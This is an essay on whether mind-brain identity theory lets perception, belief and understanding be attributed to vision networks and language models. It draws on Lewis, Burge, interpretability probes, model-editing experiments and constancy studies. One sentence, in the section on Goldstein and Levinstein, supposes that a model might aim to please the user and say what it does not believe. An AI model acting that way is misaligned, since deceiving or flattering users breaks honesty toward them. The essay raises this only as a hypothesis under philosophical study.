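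A theorist can also combine the two options, as Kim did when he accepted local reductions but denied that pain in general is a scientific kind. Kind splitting concerns which systems a finding covers, while local reduction concerns which physical state a mental term picks out in each system. If many generalizations about humans also hold for networks, a theorist can reduce locally without splitting the kind. If few do, she can do both.

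### What all believers have in common

Critics object that if belief is one physical state in people and another in networks, nobody has explained what makes both of them belief. Lewis answered that everything in a mental state M shares the property of being in whatever state occupies the M-role for its kind. He denied that this shared property is M itself, because he thought M had to cause things and such a miscellaneous property could not. For example, if someone fries meat in Footscray, the frying cooks it, and it would be absurd to add that the meat cooked because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora". According to *Lewis on multiply realizable properties*, it is difficult but not impossible for the shared property to have the required causal role.

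Lewis's answer identifies what believers have in common, but it does not explain why different physical states produce similar results. A person and a language model may both go from "the animal that spins webs" to "eight legs", and local reduction explains this separately for each system. Separate explanations are often enough, because the model learned from text that people wrote, which explains why the two agree. They are less satisfactory for vision networks that came to predict neural activity without training on neural data. A common mechanism such as Buckner's would explain the similarity between these networks and brains better than two separate identifications.

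### Variation within one person

Terence Horgan raised a more radical objection in 1993, writing that multiple realizability "might well begin at home". He thought that one person's beliefs and desires might have radically different neural realizers, perhaps even at a single moment, but emphasized that nobody knew whether they did. That year, Ronald Endicott listed evidence that different parts of one brain can come to support the same function after injury, during development or as a task changes.

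Kim and Lewis can respond by narrowing the structure or the population, since neither required it to be as wide as a species. Identifying mental states separately for each individual, or for an individual during one period, would deal with much of Endicott's evidence. It would not help if one person used two different realizers for the same mental state at the same time. The theorist would then need a separate identity for each circuit, and if she kept narrowing, each identity would cover a single event, which would turn type identity into token identity. Before accepting this, she could look for a description that the realizers share, as Lewis advised with the calculators. He suggested that a kind of thinking that some people do in the left side of the brain and others in the right might be a similar case.

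Researchers can test Horgan's conjecture more easily in a network than in a person. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test when they swapped the part of an intermediate concept that lay outside Claude's J-space. The swap sometimes changed the answer, which might suggest a second realizer, but the answer seldom changed once they prevented that part from acting through the J-space. This result is evidence against two independent realizers in that model, but only for short factual questions, and it is not evidence about how a human brain stores beliefs.

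### Functionalism about the concept

The remaining objection is that the local reductionist has become a functionalist, because she uses a causal role to decide which states count as pain. Lewis accepted the role as an account of the concept of pain and wrote that he did not know whether he was a functionalist. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020), written as a framework for work on space and time, follows him in treating functionalism as a form of reduction rather than an alternative to it. On this approach, the role defines the mental state, and scientists then find the physical state that fits the definition.

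Pruss (2021), in *Is Lewis's identity theory a type-type identity theory?*, points out that if being a state of type M consists in fulfilling a role, then whether Lewis's view is a traditional type-type identity theory depends on whether fulfilling a role counts as a physical type. Lewis's restricted identities avoid this question, because "human pain" names the state that fills the role in humans, and that state belongs to a physical type. The question returns for "pain" without a restriction, since no single physical type fills the role in every population.

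Saul Kripke's objection goes further, because he denied that "pain" could refer to different states in different circumstances. He held that it is a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation. Lewis replied by asking readers to recall a severe pain, then imagine a situation in which a different state had exactly the same role and everything else was as similar as possible. He claimed that the sufferer could not tell the two situations apart without laborious investigation. She could have done so easily if the other situation had contained no pain, so he concluded that the other state would have been pain too. Lewis admitted that his opponent could resist this argument. It also depends on what a sufferer can notice, so it offers little help with a capacity such as sorting photographs, which a network might have without noticing anything.

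Local reductionists accept that the concept of a mental state leaves open what the state is made of, but so did Smart in 1959, when he described an after-image without mentioning neurons. They still disagree with Putnam about what the word "pain" names. For Putnam, pain is the state of having some state or other that plays the pain role, while for Lewis it is the state that plays that role. Putnam and Lewis would classify a network differently only when a state's role in one system differs from its typical role in the population, as in the faulty copy.

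## Attributing perception to vision networks

A theorist who says that a vision network perceives needs evidence that some of its states represent objects as well as images. According to *Shape, Perspective, & What Is and Is Not Perceived* (2022), nearly everyone in perceptual psychology and philosophy now holds that people perceive objects and their properties, not the images that objects cause. For example, a person looking at a plate sees that it is large, round and white, even if its image on her retina is small, elliptical and yellowish. A network that labels a photograph "plate" has classified an image, but the label alone doesn't show that any of the network's states represent the plate.

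### Burge's criterion

The philosopher Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), describes perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation". His test for it is perceptual constancy, the ability to represent a property such as size, shape or color as the same while the stimulation changes. Size shows why this is hard, because the size of an object's image depends on distance too:

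image size ∝ object size / distance

An 8-centimeter cup at 40 centimeters and a 16-centimeter cup at 80 centimeters have the same ratio of size to distance, 0.2, so the size of the image cannot show which cup is there. A visual system with size constancy uses other information to settle on one. Even frogs do this. A frog snaps at small objects even when they are so close that their images are large, and it usually ignores large, distant objects whose images are small. Biologists once thought that it snapped at any small dark spot moving across its retina.

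Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote Burge's claim that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient" for perceptual representation. On his account, a constancy mechanism favors the most likely cause of the stimulation, so the resulting state is inaccurate when, in unusual conditions, the actual cause is a different one. Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, holds that the first stages of vision are not yet perceptual because, although they correlate with features of the environment and have the function of doing so, they are not by nature accurate or inaccurate.

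A network has size constancy only if some state of it stays the same as a chair moves away and changes when a bigger chair replaces it. The tolerance that image classifiers acquire is not enough for constancy, because a network that keeps applying the label "chair" as the chair moves away may have discarded information about the chair's size.

Information-theoretic accounts require less. On the simplest account, a state represents whatever causes it, so a unit that responds to edges represents edges. Burge objects that such a state could never be wrong, because something always caused it. Adams and Maher require more than Burge does. They hold that a system represents in its own right only if it can change its own behavior when it is inaccurate. They point out that shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature and can occur without one, yet nobody thinks that a shiver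 represents anything. They see no reason why indicating a distant object should be different in kind. Their requirement may be too strict, since it could exclude an animal that sees well but never learns from its mistakes.

Applying Burge's account to networks raises two difficulties. The first is that he also requires a biologically evolved function, which, read literally, would exclude every network regardless of how it performed on tests. A theorist can answer that training is similar enough to selection, since weights persist because they reduce error, much as traits persist because they help animals reproduce. If she is wrong, evidence about constancies has no bearing on whether networks perceive.

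The second difficulty is for the identity theory itself. Burge holds that what a perceptual state represents depends partly on a creature's causal relations to its environment, now or in its evolutionary past, so he denies that the brain alone determines what kind of state a perceptual state is. An identity theorist can still use constancy as evidence of perceiving, but she has to reject this part of his view or include those relations in the physical kind she identifies with the perceptual state.

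### Evidence of constancy in networks

The closest comparison with people concerns color. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, gave a network a task that 20 people had done in virtual reality. Each person memorized a gray lizard in neutral light, spent a minute in light of one of five colors, and then picked the lizard that looked the same from a set of five. One lizard (R) had the original's surface color. Another (T) sent the eye the same light that the original had sent under neutral light. The researchers estimated each person's match from repeated choices and scored it by its position between the two:

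constancy index = 100 × (distance from T to the match) / (distance from T to R)

Someone who matched surfaces perfectly would score 100 on the index, and someone who matched the light reaching the eye would score 0. The network estimated the surface color at every point in the image, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate its match. They then disrupted the cues that people are thought to use. The table shows how many points the index changed.

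| Cue disrupted | People, indoor scene | Network, indoor scene | People, outdoor scene | Network, outdoor scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average color of the scene, by recoloring objects | −75.7 | −87.1 | −72.9 | −78.4 |
| Average color of the scene, by adding objects | −23.3 | −37.1 | −13.6 | −64.0 |
| Color immediately around the lizard | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Brightest region | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.2 |

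Recoloring the objects impaired both the most. The largest disagreement came from adding objects outdoors, where the researchers say the network's estimates for the five lizards were so close together that the index became unstable. On a scale where 1 is how well people agree with one another, the network scored 0.76 overall and the best older algorithm scored about 0.57.

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues take the parallel declines as a sign of similar mechanisms. This goes further than their experiment supports, because it changed the scenes but nothing inside the network. An earlier study, *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy* (2020), also gives reason for caution. Its networks all relied on context and shared a human bias toward the colors of daylight, but their deep layers represented surface colors in significantly different ways. Because the 2026 network's initial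 training used rendered images, it is also doubtful on Burge's account that its states represent the colors of real surfaces, with which it has had no contact. The human participants saw rendered scenes too, but their visual systems had developed among real objects.

The best evidence for shape comes from *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026). The researchers tested VGGT, a network trained to predict depth and camera position from several pictures of one scene. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to pick the odd one out. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials. VGGT had no training on the task. The researchers paired the images, measured the network's confidence in its depth estimates for each pair, and took the image with the lowest-confidence pairings as its choice.

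On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT averaged 83.0 and people 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, an image model that supplies VGGT's first stage, averaged 28.5. People were also more accurate on trials where VGGT was more confident, from 63.0 percent correct where it was least confident to 92.5 percent where it was most confident. Bonnen and colleagues also report that the layer at which VGGT's answer became stable predicted people's reaction times.

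Part of the gap between the two networks may come from the scoring, because the researchers read DINOv2's choice from the similarity of its activations, not from a confidence estimate. But a low score from DINOv2 is not surprising, because a network can respond to depth cues without combining them into a stable estimate of an object's shape. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) identifies activity in DINO that responds to such cues, namely converging lines, soft shadows and changes of texture.

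The evidence for perceptual constancy is weakest for size. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models that take images and text and answer in words. Average accuracy was 72 percent on shape constancy, 59 percent on color and 58 percent on size. Larger models did better, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, scored above 90 percent overall. Sun and colleagues ask whether these scores reflect genuine constancy or only familiarity with similar images.

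Researchers can test this by making the cues misleading. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of eleven models that had to judge which of two objects was closer. The experimenters kept the true depths fixed and changed how large the objects looked or how high they appeared in the image. Accuracy dropped sharply in all five model families when either cue conflicted with the true depth. A model that judges objects to be nearer when they look larger will place large, distant objects too close and so underestimate their size.

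These errors do not by themselves show that the models fail to perceive. Burge expects a constancy mechanism to err when a normally reliable cue misleads it, and Adams and Maher stress that healthy human constancy is also incomplete. But apparent size is a poor cue to favor, since in real photographs where two objects differed clearly in apparent size, the larger-looking one was closer in only 58.1 percent of cases. In a similar test in *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), Qwen was largely insensitive to apparent size, but its depth judgments were still close to chance.

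### The four verdicts

The verdicts depend on the network. The table compares a network that labels single photographs, one like VGGT that estimates depth from several views, and that same depth-estimating network connected to a robot arm.

| Option | Labels single photographs | Estimates depth from several views | Also controls a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind splitting | Network recognition | Network depth estimation | Network depth estimation |
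| Behavior-only view | Recognition performance without perception | Matching performance without perception, but harder to defend | Grasping as well, still without perception |
| Coarse-grained kind | An early stage of perception | Perception of shape, if the mechanism is shared | Perception of shape, on the same condition |
| Local reduction | No perception, because too little of the role is filled | A borderline case | Perception-in-networks |

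A theorist who splits the kind gives the network's state its own name. Her case is strongest for the models that misjudge depth, if people do much better on the same images. It is weaker for color, because disrupting the scene affected people and the network in broadly similar ways. Color networks also differ from one another, so she might have to recognize several network kinds.

The behavior-only view fits a classifier that names a plate correctly but has no state that tracks the plate's size, shape or color. The view is harder to maintain for VGGT, because measurements from inside the network predict which trials people find difficult and how long people take to respond. But these are only correlations. Researchers could test the view by altering the activity that carries VGGT's depth estimates and checking whether its choices change to match the altered depths.

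On the coarse-grained option, the classifier and the visual cortex share the mechanism Buckner described, in which successive stages tolerate increasing variation. That mechanism explains stable labels but does not guarantee constancy, so the most a theorist can claim for the classifier is an early stage of perception. That phrase can mislead, because on Burge's view a system with only the early stages perceives nothing. VGGT is a better candidate because its depth estimates are about the scene and can be wrong. If the brain recovers shape by the same coarsely described process, both perceive shape. The behavioral match makes a shared process plausible but does not establish it.

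Local reduction requires the network to have a state that fills the role of perception. In people, objects in view cause perceptual states, which cause beliefs and guide action. VGGT has states with roughly the right causes, but their only effects are further numbers, so it is a borderline case. The classifier's states are further from filling the role because they mainly serve to produce a label.

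### Video and robots

Video helps only if it supplies new views and the network combines them. A film of a motionless cup from a fixed camera adds nothing to a photograph. When the camera moves around the cup, the changes in the image carry information about its shape, which a network can use if it is trained to relate such views but not if it processes each frame separately. The comparison between VGGT and DINOv2 suggests how much combining views matters, although Bonnen and colleagues tested sets of still images rather than video. McGrath and Russin also point to networks that follow several objects at once, an ability that a network's label for a single photograph cannot reveal. Good performance on video would therefore strengthen the case for a coarse-grained kind and weaken the behavior-only view.

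Connecting the network to a robot affects local reduction most. Suppose the arm has to pick up the 8-centimeter cup with a gripper that opens to 10 centimeters. If the network's depth state determines how far the arm reaches and whether it attempts the grasp, that state guides action as a perceptual state does in people. The verdict under local reduction then changes, even though the activity inside the network may be exactly the same as before. A theorist who classifies states by their internal mechanism should therefore keep the same verdict, unless acting leads to further training that alters the mechanism.

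Burge would not require the robot. He says in an interview that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done" (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, 2014). Adams and Maher would want to know what happens after a failed grasp. If engineers have to retrain the network, the correction comes from outside. If the robot itself revises its estimate of the cup's distance, it comes closer to meeting their requirement. It would also have to distinguish a wrong estimate from a slippery gripper, because a grasp can fail even when the estimate is accurate.

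### Perceiving and perceptual experience

Perceiving that a fire engine is red is different from having an experience with a certain quality, and the identity theory began as a theory of experience. Smart's after-image is a sensation with no orange object for it to be right or wrong about. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that what color a person perceives something as having depends mainly on causal relations to the environment, while the quality of her experience depends mainly on her brain states, though he adds that nobody understands how. Two people could therefore both perceive the engine as red while their experiences differed. Similarly, an identity theorist can say that a person and a network share a perceptual function, but that the person's experience is a brain state the network lacks. The theorist still has to explain why the experience depends on details of the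 brain that the function does not require. Even if the network lacks our kind of experience, it might still have another kind. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, do not rule out artificial conscious processing that resembles ours in some respects and differs profoundly in others, and they recommend saying which features are common and which differ. Constancy tests cannot settle whether a network has experience, because they measure only whether it gets size, shape or color right.

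## Attributing belief and understanding to language models

A language model asked "Which country is Paris in?" will answer France. It will also price a Paris hotel in euros and suggest French phrases for the trip. It is natural to say that the model believes Paris is in France, but philosophers disagree about what it means to attribute a belief, even to a person. Attributing understanding is harder still, because understanding may not be a single state in anyone.

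### Three accounts of belief

Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude to a proposition such as "Paris is in France". People can also doubt, suppose or hope that a proposition is true, so finding a state that concerns Paris and France isn't enough to show that a system believes Paris is in France. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that when the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, a system that represents a war may be recording that one has begun or aiming to start one.

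Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and has the right causal role in reasoning and action. On this account, we have to look inside a language model to learn whether it believes that Paris is in France.

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behavior. Someone who opens an umbrella may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe that the sun is strong and want shade. An observer therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires together. The account doesn't require a belief to correspond to any particular internal state, so under its simplest version even Block's look-up-table machine would have beliefs.

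Identity theorists hold that a person's belief is a brain state, but in 1956 Place proposed brain processes only for consciousness, sensation and mental imagery. He thought that believing and understanding were dispositions to behave. Lewis later extended the approach to belief. In 1974 he imagined working out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him, whereas Davidson had allowed only facts about behavior. Chalmers describes a third version for machines, which starts from a network's weights, activations and history. This version suits an identity theorist who classifies states of the network rather than the chip.

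A mind-brain identity theorist can adopt the representationalists' account of belief's causal role and look for the physical state that fills it. If the interpretationists are right, she may find no such state in models or in people, because many different internal arrangements could produce behavior that the same belief best explains.

She also has to decide whether she is looking for a standing belief or an active judgment. A sleeping person still has the standing belief that Paris is in France. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode standing beliefs in its weights and active judgments in its activations. Evidence about one may therefore not be evidence about the other.

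### Representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they act in the organized way that beliefs and desires require. On representation, they collect five conditions from competing theories:

1. The state carries information about what it represents.
2. It affects what the system does.
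3. The system reasons with it roughly as people reason with their beliefs.
4. Relations among such states mirror relations among the things represented.
5. A process of selection, such as evolution or training, gave the state its function.

They argue that language models satisfy all five. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers altered the activations as though a piece had changed color, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. In a separate test, they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one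 of the four possible opening moves, and the network still played legally in those games.

For the condition about relations, Goldstein and Levinstein cite models trained only on text. The similarities among these models' states for color words resemble, to some degree, the similarities people see among colors. Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as a process of selection.

The evidence about reasoning is less consistent. Later work suggested that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly by applying many narrow rules, some of which conflict. Other researchers found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representations in language models may be extremely complex and sensitive to context.

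Goldstein and Levinstein are less confident about action. People do much of their work in text, and some models control robots, which weakens the objection that a model can only produce text. Agents that write software now break a task into parts, test their code and revise their plans when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see this as behavior an interpretationist would naturally explain by attributing beliefs and desires, though they note that users set the goals and that a new session usually starts without memory of the last.

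They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. They consider two replies. One is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. The first reply fits active judgments better than stored ones, since every conversation uses the same weights. The second needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because without it a defender could dismiss any inconsistency as a lie.

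Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations but that it remains open whether they have beliefs and desires. A representationalist can make progress by studying the model's internal states, while an interpretationist needs to know how stable its behavior is.

### Standards for a belief-like state

With people, an experimenter can measure confidence by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one common rule, someone who gives a claim a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Suppose she is 70 percent confident. Her expected payment is higher if she reports 0.7 than if she exaggerates and reports 0.9:

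reporting 0.7: (0.7 × 0.91) + (0.3 × 0.51) = 0.79

reporting 0.9: (0.7 × 0.99) + (0.3 × 0.19) = 0.75

The payments reward honesty only if the person receiving them wants the money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive payment and might not care about it.

A model's output probabilities do not directly measure its confidence in a claim. After "Paris is in", a model might give "France" a probability of 0.6 and divide the rest among words such as "the" and "Europe". These are probabilities for the next word, so they do not show that the model is only 60 percent confident about where Paris is. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that no current method reliably measures a model's confidence.

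Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four standards for calling it belief-like:

1. Accuracy: on subjects that the model should know about, the state should usually mark true sentences as true. "Paris is in France" is a suitable test, while a disputed claim about economics is not.
2. Coherence: the markings should respect logic and survive rewording. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
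3. Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
4. Use: the model should rely on the state when it works out what to say.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. For example, a state that marked whatever most Westerners believe would also do well on questions about capital cities. Coherence is not enough either, since fiction can be coherent.

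An experimenter can test whether the model uses the state by shifting it from "true" toward "false" and asking the model whether Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe a more demanding test. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If the experimenter shifts the model's marking of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model recommends a newspaper instead, the state has affected its advice as well as its answers to true-or-false questions.

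Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard, because a state that varied from topic to topic would be hard for researchers to use. Uniformity also matters to an identity theorist, because if a model marked truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another, several different states could realize belief within one network. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. However, nobody knows whether human brains mark truths uniformly, so the theorist should not require uniformity only of networks.

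### Reading a belief and changing it

Early attempts to read beliefs from models had trouble with negated sentences. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones using a model's activations. Their test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on some negated sentences did not solve the problem.

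A probe that ignored "not" would classify a sentence and its negation the same way. It would be right about one of each pair, so its accuracy would be 50 percent, however well it had done before. The actual probes may have learned a superficial feature like this. This failure of the probes leaves open whether the model had a better representation of truth that they missed.

Other researchers have tried to change what a model believes. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues worked on GPT-J, a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". As Chalmers describes it, they proceeded in three steps:

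1. They recorded the model's activations during a normal run.
2. They ran the model again after corrupting the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris".
3. They put back the recorded activations in one place at a time to see which ones restored the answer.

Activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those in the final layer, where an effect is expected. Researchers can then adjust that middle layer's weights until the model answers "Rome". The edited model also advises people who want to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, so the change extends beyond the sentence the researchers trained it on.

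But the edit has limits. The edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem to attach to words more than to concepts, so "cheese" and "fromage" behave quite separately. The model may never have had a single state representing where the tower is, only separate links between phrases. Or it may store the fact in several places, and the researchers changed only one. In either case, the edit falls short of a complete change of belief, because a person who had fully changed their belief would normally be able to name the city when asked about the tower and the tower when asked about the city.

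Experiments on newer models give some evidence of more general states. Goldstein and Levinstein cite 2025 work that traced the steps between input and output in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and the model combined separately stored facts to answer questions. In the 2026 workspace experiments, swapping one intermediate concept for another often changed Claude's answer to fit the new concept. But that swap altered an active state during a single answer, while the Eiffel Tower edit altered the weights. Neither experiment shows that one state meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

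Chalmers observes that theories of mental content usually appeal to information, use or both. A successful probe shows that a state carries information, while editing the state shows how the model uses it. A theorist who wants to identify a belief needs both kinds of evidence about the same state.

### "The model believes that Paris is in France"

The four options give different verdicts on this sentence, and each verdict depends on evidence that could change.

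| Option | The sentence is | What would reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kind splitting | False if "believes" names the human kind; true in a changed sense if it names a network kind | Findings about human belief hold for models almost as well as from person to person |
| Behavior-only view | False | One internal state carries the fact and guides answers and plans across many wordings |
| Coarse-grained kind | True, if people and the model store and use the fact by a shared mechanism | Their mechanisms differ in ways that matter even to a coarse description |
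| Local reduction | True relative to networks of this sort, if one of their states comes close to filling the role of belief | The model has only separate links for separate wordings |

The best argument for splitting the kind concerns how beliefs change. Suppose a user tells a model that Paris became part of Belgium this morning. The model may answer accordingly for the rest of the conversation, then say in the next one that Paris is in France. A person who did this would seem to have been playing along, not changing her mind. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if the person who has it can revise it in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can revise its active states during a conversation, although its stored ones stay fixed. If they are right, the model meets Helton's requirement for active beliefs but not for stored ones,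 and people have both.

Chalmers avoids the dispute over the word "belief" by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not involve a mind. His example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The model very probably has such an attitude to the proposition that Paris is in France. But if a thermostat qualifies too, an identity theorist learns little from this about whether the model's state should be classified with human beliefs.

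Millière and Buckner reject the argument, often made by defenders of the behavior-only view, that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They call this the "redescription fallacy", because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. They add that chatbots undergo further training for other purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about people, who evolved under selection for reproduction yet keep track of many truths. The behavior-only view would be right about a model that merely reproduced a memorized sentence about Paris, but it is harder to defend if the model also uses the fact to plan a journey and researchers can change the plan by changing an internal state.

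The coarse-grained conclusion is the least secure. If the shared kind is just "a state that carries information and guides output", thermostats have such states too. A more informative kind would require brains and models to share a mechanism for storing facts and retrieving them for new purposes. The Eiffel Tower experiment located part of such a mechanism in one model, but the researchers did not compare it with human memory.

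Local reduction does not need a common mechanism. A theorist can take the population to be all copies of a model with the same weights and ask whether any state typically does what a belief about Paris does. The state may consist of several stored parts, as long as they work together. Models use a fact this familiar reliably in many contexts, so it is plausibly true that the model believes it in this sense. This is probably not true of a claim that the model accepts or rejects depending on how the user words the question.

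It is also unclear whether the state is about the actual city, since a text-only model has had contact with Paris only through what people wrote. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers reply that a word can refer through a chain of earlier uses. Most people who talk about Aristotle know him only through such a chain, and models may inherit reference in the same way. As with Burge's account of perception, an identity theorist who accepts this must either include those outside connections in the kind or describe the belief without them.

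### Understanding

"The model understands addition" is a different sort of claim. A person who understands addition can add numbers she has not seen before, notice a wrong answer and say why the order of the numbers doesn't matter. She may do one sum from memory, another on paper and a third by counting on her fingers. Understanding addition may therefore be an ability, or a family of states that support it, with no single realizer even in one person. If so, an identity theorist would be wrong to look for a single brain state of understanding, even in humans.

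Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding something as grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three varieties, each with its own kind of internal organization. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites many descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects these features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces many memorized facts with a compact procedure that covers them all.

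Beckmann and Queloz's example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature affects output rather than merely correlating with the bridge. However, a state forced so far beyond its normal range may have effects it lacks in ordinary use. Chalmers also notes that other bridges can activate the feature, though Beckmann and Queloz allow for weak responses of this kind.

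The clearest example of a general procedure comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network represents each number as an angle and combines the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 becomes:

270° + 150° = 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock

At first the network memorized its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned the general method and did well on both. It then lost the parts that had stored individual answers. This sudden shift from memorizing to generalizing is called "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz argue that it is hard to explain if networks are merely collections of statistical associations.

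A skeptic can accept all these mechanisms and still doubt that they explain much of what language models do. The addition network had one narrow, formal task, while a chatbot learns from a huge and varied body of text. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated skepticism, which holds that models succeed mainly on problems close to their training examples and fail when a problem changes in a way that should not matter. They cite models that solved advanced mathematics problems but made mistakes on variations of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Newer models may answer those variations correctly, but a correct answer to a well-known puzzle would not show how they reached it.

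Interventions and tracing can show which mechanism a model uses. Geonhee Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that stored knowledge about the world can override it when the two conflict. This fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that sophisticated and crude mechanisms coexist in the same model, and that researchers should ask which ones are responsible for a given performance. Their view answers the skeptic who says that models never understand, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to trust a model's next answer, because she may not know which mechanism will produce it.

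### Four verdicts on understanding

A theorist who divides understanding of addition into separate kinds should begin with the human case. If memory for sums and a general procedure for addition are separate kinds in people, then "understands addition" is already a loose description. The claim that a model understands addition is false if the phrase refers to the particular set of states found in people, and true in a changed sense if it refers to the network's method. She should reconsider the division if the model's procedure produces the same errors as a human one and transfers to new problems in the same way, since findings about one would then help predict the other.

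On the behavior-only view, the case for attributing understanding to a model could be stronger than the case for attributing belief. If understanding addition is purely an ability, then "the model understands addition" is true of any model that adds reliably under varied conditions, even if it shares no psychological state with humans. Someone who also requires the right sort of process, as Block did for intelligence, would call the sentence false. It would also be false on the behavior-only view if the model's performance collapsed when experimenters changed the wording or used longer numbers.

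On the coarse-grained option, whether the sentence is true depends largely on how the theorist describes the procedure. If the kind includes any process that works for all numbers in some range, the sentence is true of many networks but also of a pocket calculator. If the kind requires the steps children learn at school, it excludes a network that adds by combining angles. A better description would also require the procedure to be connected to other knowledge, such as what addition is useful for. The sentence would then be true of a language model only if researchers found the same connections in the model and in people.

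Local reduction runs into difficulty with humans because there may be no single brain state that fills the role of understanding addition, and so no single human identity to compare with the network's. The theorist can still identify each component separately, such as a person's memory that 7 + 5 = 12 or a network's circuit for combining angles. "The model understands addition" is then true relative to such networks if they have enough of the components, and false if further tests show that most are missing. A simpler identity would be possible if researchers discovered one state common to all human understanding of addition, but the evidence doesn't suggest that there is one.

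### Predicting what a model will do

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. For example, many will accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", although the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Suppose an engineer wants to use a language model to check arguments and wonders whether it will make the same mistake.

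If human and model beliefs belong to one coarse-grained kind, and the mechanism they share produces the effect, the engineer has reason to expect the effect in the model before running any test. If she puts them in separate kinds, the human finding gives her a hypothesis but little evidence about the model. On the behavior-only view, she can extend a pattern that both people and models have already shown, but she has no reason to expect them to match on the next pattern. Under local reduction, she needs a separate law for the model unless the effect follows from the role of belief itself.

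Millière and Buckner report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models in 2024, and that models were less confident on problems that took people longer. These results are some evidence against splitting the kind, though models may have learned the bias from text written by people who had it. Other findings about people apply less well to models. For example, people usually keep what they learn from one day to the next, while a model without added memory loses what it learned in a conversation.

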